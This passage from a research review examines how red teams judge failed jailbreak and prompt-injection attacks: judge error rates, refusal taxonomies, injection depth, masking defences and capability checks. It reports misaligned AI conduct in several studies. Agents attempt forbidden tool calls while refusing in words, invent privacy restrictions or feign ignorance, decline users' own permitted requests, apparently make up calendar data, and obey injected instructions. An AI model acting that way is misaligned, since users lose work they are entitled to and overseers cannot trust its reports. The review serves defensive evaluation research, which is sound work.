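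JADES breaks the harmful request into smaller questions, gives each a weight, and scores how well the response answers them. It agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. StrongREJECT, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, agreed with the labels on 89.5% and 93.0%.

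The JailbreakBench evaluator, which gives a single overall verdict, was right on 85.5% of the second set, but an evaluator that called every attack a failure would have scored 78%, since only 73 of the 330 attacks had succeeded. Of the attacks it flagged as successful, 64.7% were. The first set comes from the JADES paper itself and may have favoured its method, but the second came from the developers of a rival method. Most of the responses are from models as old as Llama 2 and GPT-4.

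*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) was much more pessimistic about automated judges. Its team attacked four open-weight models and used a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT to judge the responses. People then reviewed 6,642 responses that this judge had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437 were. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance.

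The selection of responses probably explains much of the difference from Mu's results. The team labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the subset contained no easy refusals, and every harmless response in it was one that StrongREJECT had already misjudged. "Coin flip" fairly describes how judges perform on those hard cases, but not on a whole log. The selection also means that nobody checked the responses StrongREJECT rated safe for successful attacks, and missing those is the more worrying error for anyone studying refusals. A vote among several judges doesn't solve the problem either, because for some kinds of request nearly all the judges gave the same wrong label.

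### What a small error rate does to the count

Even a good judge can produce misleading totals when few attacks succeed. Take an invented exercise of 1,000 attempts in which 20 truly succeed. The judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 3% of the failures:

| | Judge says "success" | Judge says "failure" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 real successes | 18 | 2 |
| 980 real failures | 29 | 951 |
| **Total** | **47** | **953** |

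The team reports a success rate of 4.7% when the true rate is 2%, and 29 of the 47 successes it counted are false. If the developer improves the model until only two attacks in 1,000 succeed, the same judge will flag about 32 as successes, of which 30 are false. As the model becomes more robust, the judge's mistakes account for a larger share of the reported rate.

In general:

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

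Here p is the true success rate, s is the share of successes the judge catches, and f is the share of failures it wrongly flags. A team that knows s and f can work backwards:

p = (reported rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the example, this gives (0.0474 − 0.03) ÷ 0.87, or 2%. But the result is sensitive to f. If the judge really flags 4% of failures and the team believes it flags 3%, the corrected rate is 3.1%, about one and a half times the true rate of 2%.

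*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the share of flagged responses that are real successes. Here that gives 1.8%. This correction removes the false alarms but does not count the two successes the judge missed.

Those two responses matter to anyone who wants to learn from refusals, but they are hard to find. A random sample of 100 from the 953 "failures" would include at least one of them only about one time in five. They are also probably atypical, since a response that the judge misclassifies may well begin like a refusal. The 29 false alarms are missing from the failures, and some of them may be the borderline refusals most worth studying. Checking all 47 flagged responses by hand is quick and would restore them.

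### Partial answers and refusals that don't last

Researchers define refusal differently, and better judges can't settle the cases where those definitions conflict. Suppose a model replies that it can't help with phishing, then writes a complete phishing email as an example of what to avoid. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), a study of words that trigger refusals, would count this as a refusal because the response contains a sentence declining the request. *SomaliBench Eval* would count it as compliance. The first rule suits a study of what makes a model produce refusal statements, but a red team using it would count successful attacks like this one as refusals.

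A model can also give the user nothing of value without ever declining. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, defines partial compliance as general information that the user can't act on, with no refusal wording, and groups it with refusals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses the term for some relevant information with heavy caveats or incomplete instructions, and counts it as harmful. So a response labeled partial compliance can be a refusal in one study and a successful attack in another.

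The *Door-in-the-Face* study avoids this with a third label, "partial", for responses that give a narrower or watered-down version of what the user wanted. Its judge also has to label the content the model delivered and ignore the framing around it. This seems the better approach for studying failed attacks, because doubtful cases aren't counted as either refusals or compliance until someone has read them.

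A model may also say it can't do something because it lacks the ability. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a refusal only if the model declines because the request is harmful or not allowed, so a reply that the necessary tool is unavailable doesn't qualify. *RefusalBench* (2026) groups "non-responsive" answers with direct and indirect refusals, although a model might fail to respond because it didn't understand. Three model judges labeled each response in that paper. They gave three different labels on 257 items, and on 256 of those they disagreed only about the type of refusal. These disagreements hardly affect the overall refusal rate, but they are a serious limitation for sorting refusals by cause.

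### The MLCommons scoring scheme

The most detailed attempt to deal with mixed responses is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. It treats refusal as an intermediate signal and bases the verdict on two other scores, which measure whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable (legitimisation) and whether it helps someone carry that behaviour out (enablement).

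| Score | Legitimisation | Enablement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuses, discourages or condemns | Gives no useful information |
| 1 | Describes neutrally | Gives background or common knowledge |
| 2 | Endorses or excuses, or complies as if the request were routine | Gives specific help the user can act on |

An automated set of judges works through each response in order:

1. It checks for a clear refusal. A clear refusal scores 0 on both scales and does not violate the standard.
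2. It checks whether the response is in a cipher, code or some other disguise, and decodes it if necessary.
3. It scores legitimisation from 0 to 2.
4. It scores enablement from 0 to 2.
5. It applies the violation rule. In nine of the eleven categories of harm, a response violates the standard if either score is 2. For privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts.

The response that condemns phishing and then supplies the email scores 0 for legitimisation and 2 for enablement, so it is a violation. A few neutral remarks about how phishing emails create urgency would score 1 and 1, which is not a violation. If the software misclassifies the condemnation as a clear refusal in the first step, however, the response gets two zeros and the email goes unnoticed.

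A violation is not quite the same as a successful attack, because a useless phishing email would probably still score 2 for legitimisation if the model wrote it without objecting.

Nine people tested the scheme on 40 responses. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 for legitimisation and 0.63 for enablement. Agreement on the verdict can be higher because different scores can lead to the same verdict. For example, if one rater gives a response 1 and 2 and another gives it 2 and 2, both have found a violation. The 0.88 is reassuring for a benchmark that needs only the verdict. But someone studying refusals needs to know whether the model condemned the request or merely described it, and the raters agreed much less about that. One person labelled the other 819 responses in the reference set, so there is no measure of agreement for those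 labels.

On that reference set, the automated judges passed 16.4% of violating responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as violations. MLCommons had tuned them to miss as few violations as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. It warns against treating the benchmark's absolute rates as precise, and the error rates support that warning. Judges that flag 37.9% of safe responses should report a violation rate of about 37.9% if every response is safe, and a higher rate if some aren't, but the benchmark reported 18.65% under attack. The judges must have behaved differently on the benchmark than on the reference set, so the measured error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's results.

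### Agents that refuse and act anyway

All of these methods are applied to text, but an agent's text may not match what it does with its tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in simulated jobs in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. They looked for runs in which the model attempted a forbidden tool call but refused the request in its final message. They used fixed rules to check the tool calls, and the full experiment produced 17,420 usable results.

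All six models at least sometimes refused in words while also attempting something forbidden. This happened in 219 of about 4,500 runs even when the system prompt told the models to check that an action was authorised. The problem was worst for GPT-5.2 under a prompt that encouraged tool use, where 211 of its 266 verbal refusals (79.3%) came with a forbidden attempt. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the same prompt was 7.2%.

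Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the last message, after all tool calls had ended, and excluded runs where that message contained personal data. A model that opened a patient's file, realised the problem and declined to share the contents would therefore count. The refusal came late, but the user still learned nothing. If the model had already exported the file, the refusal would be worthless. The rules also flagged 3.8% of legitimate tasks, and 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2.

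Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, put 384 harmful requests to each of five open-weight models, first in an ordinary chat and then, in separate runs, with tools available. Between 10% and 52% of the requests a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the matching run. A refusal in chat is therefore weak evidence about what the same model will do as an agent. The results can't show that a model contradicts itself, because the two answers come from different conversations and the requests in the tool runs were reworded to name the tools.

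A low rate of unsafe calls can also mislead. Command R7B had the lowest rate in that study, but it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It seems to have done less harm because it seldom acted, not because it chose its actions well.

Testers need to record an agent's tool calls as well as its text, including calls that other software blocked. In some of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, a separate program blocked forbidden calls. The models attempted these calls about as often as they did without it, although the experiment could have missed a difference smaller than about ten percentage points. If such a run ends with a refusal, a tester who reads only the last message will credit the model with stopping an attack that the program blocked.

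## What kinds of refusal have been catalogued, and are the stated reasons true?

Once testers know which responses are refusals, they could sort them using several existing catalogues, though researchers built these for different purposes. One lists the requests a model should decline, another sorts refusals by what was wrong with the request, and a third sorts them by how the model words its answer. A red team may not be able to learn from any of these why its attacks failed, because the reason a model gives for refusing may have little to do with what made it refuse.

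### Requests a model should decline

In 2024 most safety tests covered only dangerous requests. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), a post from a non-profit research institute, argued that models should also hold back from directly answering several kinds of harmless request:

- **Incomplete requests** rest on a false assumption or leave out something the model needs. One example asks when George Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*.
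- **Unsupported requests** go beyond what the model can do or know, such as a question about events after its training data ends.
- **Indeterminate requests** have no single right answer, such as which country is best.
- **Humanising requests** treat the model as a person, for instance by asking what being human is like.

These groups, together with dangerous requests, form the taxonomy behind CoCoNot ("contextually, comply not"), a dataset for training and testing models. Noncompliance here covers more than refusal. It includes pointing out the mistake about Orwell and asking the user to clarify a vague question. To catch over-refusal, the dataset also includes harmless requests that resemble bad ones, such as how to break into the car detailing business.

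In Ai2's tests, leading models of the time complied with as many as 30% of the incomplete and unsupported requests. When a user wanted a diagram of the nervous system, GPT-4 wrote a description and didn't mention that it couldn't draw. Those models are long out of date, but developers can still use the taxonomy to decide what a good response would be before they see the model's answer. It is less useful for sorting a red team's results, because nearly everything a red team sends falls into one category, dangerous requests.

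### What was wrong with the request

Later in 2024, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, started from refusals that already existed. They searched public datasets used in post-training and sorted what they found into 16 categories. One of the 16 is "not a refusal", and another covers exceptions, such as translating a text that the user supplied. That leaves 14 kinds of refusal in two groups:

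| The model should not do it | The model cannot do it |
|---|---|
| The developer's instructions forbid it | It can't handle the medium, such as images or audio |
| It would be illegal | It lacks the skill |
| It would spread hazardous information | The events came after its training data ends |
| It would infringe intellectual property | Nobody knows the answer |
| It would invade someone's privacy | The answer wasn't in its training data |
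| The content is explicit or offensive | The user left out necessary context |
| | It has no personal opinions or identity |
| | The request rests on a false premise |

Whether a model refuses because it can't do something or because it shouldn't matters for safety. A model that declines to send a phishing email because it has no email account may comply once someone connects it to one, but the new tool should make no difference if it declines because it shouldn't help with fraud.

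People found the refusals hard to sort. Eight annotators divided the 8,650 cases among themselves, starting from labels suggested by GPT-4o. Four people also labelled 501 of the cases independently, without suggestions. At least three of the four had a label in common in more than 70% of these cases, but all four chose the same single category in only 27%. In 10.2%, they used four or more categories between them. Each person's agreement with the majority was between 0.50 and 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

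Von Recum and colleagues deliberately chose varied and unusual refusals for this sample, so a typical set would probably be easier to label. Some difficulty would remain because the categories overlap. For example, a text-only model that declines to draw an explicit picture both cannot and should not draw it. Many refusals also included no reason, so the annotators had to infer one from the request. Such a label describes what a person would object to in the request, but the model may have reacted to something else.

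The data also differ from what a red team would collect. The researchers found few jailbreaks and did not try to cover them, though they suggest jailbreaks could form their own category. They found no refusals about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### How the model words its answer

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, borrowed from the study of how people turn each other down. Their taxonomy has three layers:

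1. **Action.** The model complies fully, complies partly or does not comply. Coders judge this by what the response delivers and ignore what it announces.
2. **Reason.** If the model did not comply, it gave no reason, or it cited its abilities, its rules or ethics. Ethical reasons include harm and illegality.
3. **Form.** The refusal is explicit or implied. Coders also note 11 other features, such as an apology, a negative judgement of the request, or an offer of different help.

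The team sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, for 3,200 responses. Only 12 of the models were distinct, because the other four were repeats with extended reasoning switched on. In 77% of the responses, the model did not comply. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% cited its abilities.

Two of the researchers labelled 100 responses independently and agreed on every label in the first two layers. GPT-5.5, which labelled the full set, matched their final labels on 95 of the 100 actions and 72 of the 77 reasons. This is far better agreement than von Recum and colleagues achieved, but the task was easier because there were only four kinds of reason, and a coder who found none could record that instead of guessing. The two researchers had also developed the definitions together. Some of the finer features were harder to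 recognise. Claude Opus 4.8, tried as an alternative judge, found only six of 20 cases in which a model recommended a morally better course of action.

Many refusals contain more than one reason, and the coding rules favour the one closest to the words that decline the request. A refusal that cites both the model's guidelines and the law could therefore change category if its sentences were reordered. Von Recum and colleagues considered a category for ethical reasons but dropped it because appeals to ethics accompanied so many of the other reasons. Their taxonomy therefore lacks the category that is most common in the other one.

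OpenAI's models changed their wording a great deal between 2024 and 2026:

| Model | Refusals with no reason | Refusals with an ethical reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 73% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 87% |

Apologies almost disappeared over the same period, from 94% of GPT-4o's refusals to 4% of GPT-5.3's. Anthropic's models also stopped apologising, but Claude Opus 3, the earliest in the study, already tended to pass moral judgement on requests. The move from bare refusals to ethical reasons therefore applies to OpenAI's models, not the whole industry.

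Li and colleagues suggest that the bare refusals of older models may reflect cruder safety training. These refusals may also reflect a choice of style. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes an OpenAI specification under which models should keep most refusals to a brief apology and statement that they can't help, and should never be "preachy". GPT-4o's refusals fit that description well. If developers can train a model to omit its reasons, they can also train it to give reasons without changing what leads it to refuse.

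### One refusal under three taxonomies

The model might answer the earlier phishing request, the one hidden in a story, with "I'm sorry, but I can't write that email. Tricking people into giving up their passwords is illegal. I can explain how to spot these messages instead." The middle column shows one way to classify this invented reply, and the last column shows what would change if the model had said only "I can't help with that."

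| Taxonomy | The full reply | The short reply |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | A dangerous request, which the model should decline | The same |
| Von Recum and colleagues | Should not: illegal, and perhaps hazardous information | Probably the same, inferred from the request |
| Li and colleagues | Did not comply; ethical reason; explicit, with an apology, a negative judgement and an offer of other help | Did not comply; no reason; explicit |

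CoCoNot confirms that the model was right to decline but doesn't record how it declined. A tester could use von Recum's categories to count refusals involving crime and those involving privacy, but not to tell the explained refusal from the unexplained one. Li's scheme separates those two but doesn't record the subject, so a refusal to write a burglary manual could receive the same labels as the full reply.

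All three leave out the user's cover story. The labels would be the same if the user had asked for the phishing email outright, so a red team can't use them to learn which disguises the model recognized or what in the request caused the refusal.

### Invented reasons

A stated reason is the explanation a model gives for refusing, which testers can find by reading. A cause is a factor that, if changed, would have changed the response. To find one, testers generally have to change something and run the model again.

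Some stated reasons are untrue. *Refusal Steering* (2025), a study of politically sensitive topics, has a category for "feigned ignorance", in which a model avoids a subject by pretending not to know well-established facts. In one example, the model says it can't recall what evolution is. An annotator who believed this would classify the refusal as an inability.

In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) looked for false reasons by breaking agents' tools. Singh gave four models 30 routine office requests, such as looking up a customer's profile, and 12 mock tools. Each tool reported success but returned unusable data in one of four forms: an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code, or a record with almost everything missing. Nothing in the agents' instructions or the tool descriptions restricted access. An honest agent would have said that the tool had returned no usable data.

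Of the 480 runs, 84 ended in errors, mostly because Llama agents kept retrying until they hit a limit. In the other 396, the agents admitted the problem in 43.2% and treated the failure as a real result in 56.6%, for example by reporting that a customer had no transactions. Only one response (0.25%) fell into the category for invented restrictions.

Singh then repeated the experiment with an added instruction to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted information. The agents now invented a restriction in 15 of 380 valid runs, or 3.95%. One told a user that it couldn't look up a patient's allergies because of "privacy and security protocols", when the tool had returned nothing useful.

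The increase is too large to be chance, and it appeared in all four models, but the counts are small. GPT-4o went from none to six in 120 runs, and the smallest Llama model from none to two in 65. Singh reports a 15.6-fold increase overall, but that figure depends on the only case in the first experiment, in which the agent said the task exceeded the functions available to it, a claim about ability rather than policy. A safer summary is that such excuses went from almost never to about one response in 25. A person who checked the 16 cases without seeing the automated judge's labels agreed with the judge on 15. All four models date from 2024, so the rate for current agents could be very different.

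Nine of the 15 cases in which agents blamed privacy involved the medical records tool, although only two of the 30 requests used it. That tool accounted for at most 32 of the 380 runs, so agents blamed privacy in more than a quarter of the runs involving it. The other six cases involved contracts, user profiles and staff records, and none involved stock levels or account balances. The agents seem to have used privacy as an excuse where it would sound plausible.

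However, Singh did not repeat the requests with working tools. An agent that had just read an instruction about privacy might have withheld a medical record even if the tool had retrieved one. Privacy would then be a genuine, though overcautious, reason for refusing. The experiment does show that one added instruction changed how agents explained the same failures. A red team that relied on such explanations could credit a safeguard with stopping an attack when a tool had failed.

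### Words that trigger refusals

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a stated reason can differ from the cause, because the experiment controlled what the models learned. Kim and Kim took small open models that had not yet learned to refuse and trained them on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 responses to dangerous requests. Some copies learned from responses that combined a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help") with an explanation of the danger, and others from the explanations alone.

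A Llama model trained on the combined responses refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, on the grounds that this could cause harm. To find which words affected the model, the researchers removed words from the questions and measured how much its uncertainty about the first word of its answer changed. They then inspected 153 harmless questions by hand. The model depended mainly on alarming words or on words with little meaning in 136 of them (89%), while the copy trained on explanations alone did so in three.

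The researchers also tested a change that had nothing to do with danger. They put "Thank you for asking!" at the start of every explanation and trained another copy:

| What the training responses contained | Harmless but alarming-sounding questions answered |
|---|---|
| Explanation only | 71% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and explanation | 44% |
| Stock refusal and explanation | 39% |

A polite greeting in the training data made the model much more likely to refuse harmless questions. Kim and Kim think any fixed opening encourages a model to connect alarming words with a set pattern of response. A user who reads that balloons might cause harm cannot know that the format of the training examples was partly responsible for the refusal.

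In another test, the researchers added the stock refusal only to training responses to requests containing a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, such as questions about photography, compared with 88% when it had learned from explanations alone. Its answers to questions with the other four words changed much less, except for those about money.

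These models were small, with at most nine billion parameters in the main experiments, and were trained on only 256 safety examples. Commercial models receive far more varied training, so the 89% figure shouldn't be applied to them. The questions were also harmless, and a model that is easily confused by such questions might still respond to the meaning of a dangerous request.

Other research suggests that larger models' stated reasons for refusing may also differ from the actual causes. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found signs that a model commits to refusing before its upper layers specify whether the grounds are ignorance or safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that amplifying different patterns of internal activity changed the kind of reason a model gave. Explanations also vary by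 developer. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), researchers inserted text into models' responses and asked the models whether they had meant to write it. When Llama models disowned the text, they cited policy about half the time, while Qwen models most often said only that they hadn't intended it.

### Can a stated reason predict the next response?

Explanations can still be useful when they are imperfect. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, count an explanation as faithful if it helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted the decision in a slightly different case, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement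 that the explanation provided:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain would be 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same decision, which suggests that its own contain some information the other models lack.

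But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers on each side were equal. When the researchers swapped the men with the four women on the other side, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues did not study refusals, and developers train the wording of refusals more deliberately than they train explanations of medical predictions, so the gains could be smaller for refusals. A red team could measure them with the same method. For the phishing refusal, it could ask predictors how the model would respond to three new requests: the same email inside a different story, a version that avoids the word "password", and a genuine notice telling staff to reset their passwords. If the model really refused because the email would trick people, it should refuse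 the first two and write the third. If the stated reason doesn't improve the predictions, testers have little basis for recording it as an explanation.

### What wording reveals about robustness

The results from Li and colleagues give little evidence that models that offer good reasons for refusing are harder to attack, even with undisguised requests. Llama 3.1 8B declined the largest share of harmful requests, 91.5%, but gave no reason in 77% of its refusals. Qwen3-32B gave an ethical reason in 75% of its refusals but declined only 63% of the requests. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that explanations make a model weaker, but it does mean that a tester can't rank models by how well they explain themselves.

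Explanations do seem to help as training material. Kim and Kim tested their models on four sets of jailbreak-style prompts. Llama models complied with an average of 25% of the prompts after training on stock refusals alone and 20% after training on explanations alone. The difference was larger for Mistral models, at 27% and 15%. Adding the stock refusal to the explanation barely changed either result. But these figures show the effect of training data, which a tester can't infer from the finished model's responses alone.

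Stated reasons are useful for deciding which refusals to investigate. If a model turns down a phishing story because it won't depict a gun, the tester should send the story again without the gun. If a model says it lacks the tool or information to do something harmful, the tester should supply it and try again. If a new version of a model refuses as often as the old one but gives different reasons, its training has probably changed, and old attacks are worth repeating.

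A reason that fits the request is harder to interpret. If a model refused only because the request contained the word "password", its refusal might still state that phishing is illegal, because that is the most likely objection. Refusals that look sensible can therefore hide a weakness as easily as those that give no reason, and testers who investigate only odd-looking reasons will miss it.

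## Did the safeguard hold, or did the attack fail for another reason?

Since stated reasons can be wrong, and many failed attacks come with none at all, testers have to look for the cause themselves. At least eight explanations can fit the same "failed" entry in a log:

| Why the attack failed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The payload never reached the model | The injection is on a page the agent didn't open | Look at what the model read |
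| The model didn't understand it | The request is in a cipher it can't read | Send a harmless request in the same cipher |
| The task was beyond its ability | The agent tries to forward a file but can't work the form | Have the user ask for the same action |
| A separate filter blocked it | A classifier holds back the finished answer | Read the filter's log, or switch it off |
| The model refused the wrapper | It reacts to an instruction to ignore its rules | Put a harmless request in the same wrapper |
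| The model refused the content | It recognises the phishing email | Put the same request in other wrappers |
| The model suspected a test | The attacker's address looks made up | Make the details realistic |
| The judge was wrong | The attack succeeded after all | Have a person read the response |

A refusal is clearly successful only if the model is responding to the harmful content of the request. If it is responding to the framing around that content, the same request could succeed in a different framing.

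It makes sense to check the judge's verdict first and then whether the payload reached the model, because both checks are quick and can make the others unnecessary. If the instruction never reached the model, for example, there is no refusal to explain.

### Attacks that never arrived

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) measured how often this happens. A ReAct agent reasons about its task, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Rashidi wrote 20 office scenarios that an agent could complete with three tools, for example by searching for a file, reading it and writing a note. In each trial, one tool's output also contained a malicious instruction. Depth, from 1 to 5, is that tool's position in the expected sequence.

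The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. An attack succeeded if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in a call to a tool that takes action, such as sending email. For each failure, Rashidi compared the number of tools the agent had called with the depth of the injection. If the agent had called one tool and the injection was in the second, the payload had never reached the agent. If the agent had called two or more, Rashidi counted the failure as resistance.

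| Depth | Followed the injection | Resisted it | Never met it | ASR | Followed it, of those that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | **18** | **19** | **63** | **18%** | **49%** |

An ASR of 18% makes the agent look fairly robust, with 82 failed attacks out of 100. But in 63 of those 82 failures the agent never met the payload. It met one in only 37 trials and obeyed it in 18 of them, or 49%. The two rates are related by a simple formula:

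ASR = share of trials that met the payload × share of those that followed it

Here that is 0.37 × 0.49, or 18%. The lower figure is how often this set of attacks worked. The higher one is a better guide to what the agent does when it reads an injection, and the attack success rate would probably move towards it if the same agent were given longer tasks.

The placement of the attacks lowered the attack success rate considerably. Every scenario needed only three tools, so the agent had no ordinary reason to look where the 40 attacks at depths 4 and 5 were placed. Without those attacks, the success rate is 30%, and the agent followed 56% of the injections it encountered.

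The 49% figure is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval would be about 33% to 64% if the 37 trials were independent, but they aren't, because the same 20 scenarios recur at every depth. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents. The count of tool calls can be misleading, because an agent may call tools out of order. A programming error also left five combinations of scenario and depth with no payload to find.

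In the last column of the table, the agent seems to resist injections better when it meets them later. Rashidi suggests that by then the agent has formed an understanding of its task and is more likely to treat the injection as noise. That may be true, but only seven trials met the payload at depth 2 and seven at depth 3, and the scenarios that got that far may differ from the others in ways that affect the result.

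The label "resisted" may overstate what happened, because it means only that the agent could have acted on the injection and didn't. Rashidi distinguishes principled rejection, where the agent recognises the instruction as illegitimate, from incidental bypass, where it carries on with its task because the instruction is irrelevant to it. Counting tool calls can't separate the two. In one trial with another model, the agent read an instruction to change someone's permissions, then reported that its audit was complete and no action was needed. Rashidi considers this consistent with principled rejection, but the agent never mentioned the instruction and may have passed over it. At most 19 of the 82 attack failures were successful refusals, and the true number could be much lower.

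That other model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which followed no injections at any depth. At depth 1 it called at least one tool in 11 of 20 trials. In the other nine it called no tools, so no injection could reach it. Those attacks failed because the agent didn't do its job, which is hardly a success for the safeguard. When a user asked about the week's meetings, it answered without opening the calendar, presumably by making the meetings up. In all four scenarios about deleting data, it called no tools and instead declined the user's own request, cited missing permissions or suggested doing the job by hand.

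Rashidi warns that Haiku's attack success rate would move from 0% towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if the model had to use its tools every time. The results don't support this, because Haiku resisted in all 11 trials where it used them. However, the evidence for its resistance at depth 1 comes from those 11 trials, not all 20.

### Defences that hide the payload

Sometimes developers keep the payload away from the model on purpose. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) hide from the agent any web page content that the site's owner can't vouch for, such as reviews and comments. If the agent needs information from the hidden text, it asks a second, isolated model, which can return only restricted answers such as a number, a date, or yes or no. None of the attacks in their security test succeeded.

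Masking is a stronger safeguard than hoping the model will refuse, but the 0% doesn't measure what the agent would do if the mask missed something. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, report that a mask can miss text when a language model decides what to hide. With Qwen3.8-27B, the masking method missed 44.1% of the untrusted free text, while their own method missed none. Seip and colleagues were promoting a competing design, and Nikolić and colleagues assume in their main experiments that site owners label the untrusted parts themselves. Still, a developer who relies on masking should also test the agent without it.

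The reverse mistake is to credit a defence that did nothing. *Prismata* (2026), which presents another defence for web agents, points out that an attack can fail without the defence acting, because the agent sometimes ignores the injection on its own. In one of its tests, a set of attacks had only one success with the defence switched off. The defence prevented that success, but the other attempts failed even without it.

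### Agents that fail at the attacker's task

An agent may also accept the attacker's instruction but fail to carry it out. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses simulated versions of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. The attacker can write posts, comments and issues like any user, but doesn't control the rest of the site. The benchmark has 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing their email address. Each goal is combined with two ordinary user tasks and two styles of injection, for 84 cases.

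The benchmark scores each attack twice. A model judge reads the agent's reasoning and actions and decides whether the attack diverted it from the user's task. A fixed rule then checks whether the attacker got the intended result. Four of the 13 configurations show how far apart the scores can be:

| Agent | Attack diverted it | Attacker's goal completed | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
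| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained to give web content low priority | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o, with a warning in its system prompt | 16.7% | 0.0% | 86.9% |

The last two agents would tie for first place if ranked by fewest completed attacks, even though one started following the attacker's instructions more than half the time and finished fewer than a third of its user's tasks, while the other usually ignored the attacker and did what the user wanted.

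Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". They labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand in one configuration and found that it began by following the attacker in nearly half the cases. Sometimes it then returned to the user's task, but often it got confused and did something irrelevant, even when its reasoning showed that it was still trying to obey the attacker. The researchers had chosen easy user tasks, while the attackers' goals usually took several steps. On a harder set of ordinary tasks, with no attacker, the agents they tested succeeded only 2% to 21% of the time.

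An agent protected by its own clumsiness becomes less safe as it improves. The o1 agent had the best score on the ordinary tasks and also completed the most attacks. Newer agents are much more capable than the old ones in the study, so developers shouldn't expect clumsiness to stop attacks now.

Test settings can have the same effect. In experiments for *Heads of Security* (2026), the software stopped any run that exceeded 12,288 tokens (fragments of text) in total, or 8,192 in a single model call, and scored both the user's task and the attacker's as failures. Limits like these are often necessary, and the researchers left out some tasks that could exceed them. But an agent that was following the attacker's instructions when it reached the limit hasn't resisted the attack, so runs stopped this way need their own label.

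### Checking what the agent can do

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, offer the best published way to separate inability from defence. They gave each of 505 attacks on web agents a harmless partner that needed the same actions. If the attack tried to make the agent download a malicious file, the partner removed the malicious content and had the user ask for a download through the same button. If the agent fails at the attack but completes the partner, they record a defence success. If it fails at both, they record a capability failure and leave the case out:

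ASR = attack successes ÷ (attack successes + defence successes)

The team tested six harnesses, the software that reads pages for a model, plans its steps and turns its decisions into clicks. For Agent-E, 38.7% of cases were capability failures. Excluding these cases, its attack success rate (ASR) was 20.2%, but counting them as failed attacks would have lowered it to about 12%. For Skyvern 2.0, which was much better at completing tasks, the same change would have lowered the ASR only from 42.0% to about 36%. Counting every failure as a defence therefore overstates security most for the less capable system.

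The method can count an unreliable agent's failures as defence successes. Suppose an agent has no defences and completes half the tasks it is given. Out of 100 attacks, about 50 will succeed. The agent will complete the harmless version of about 25 of the other 50, and the method will count those 25 as defence successes. Wu and colleagues repeated their full benchmark three times with two of the models and found that overall results varied little, but stable totals don't guarantee that each label is right. Running every attack and its harmless version several times would show whether the agent completes the attack less often than the harmless version.

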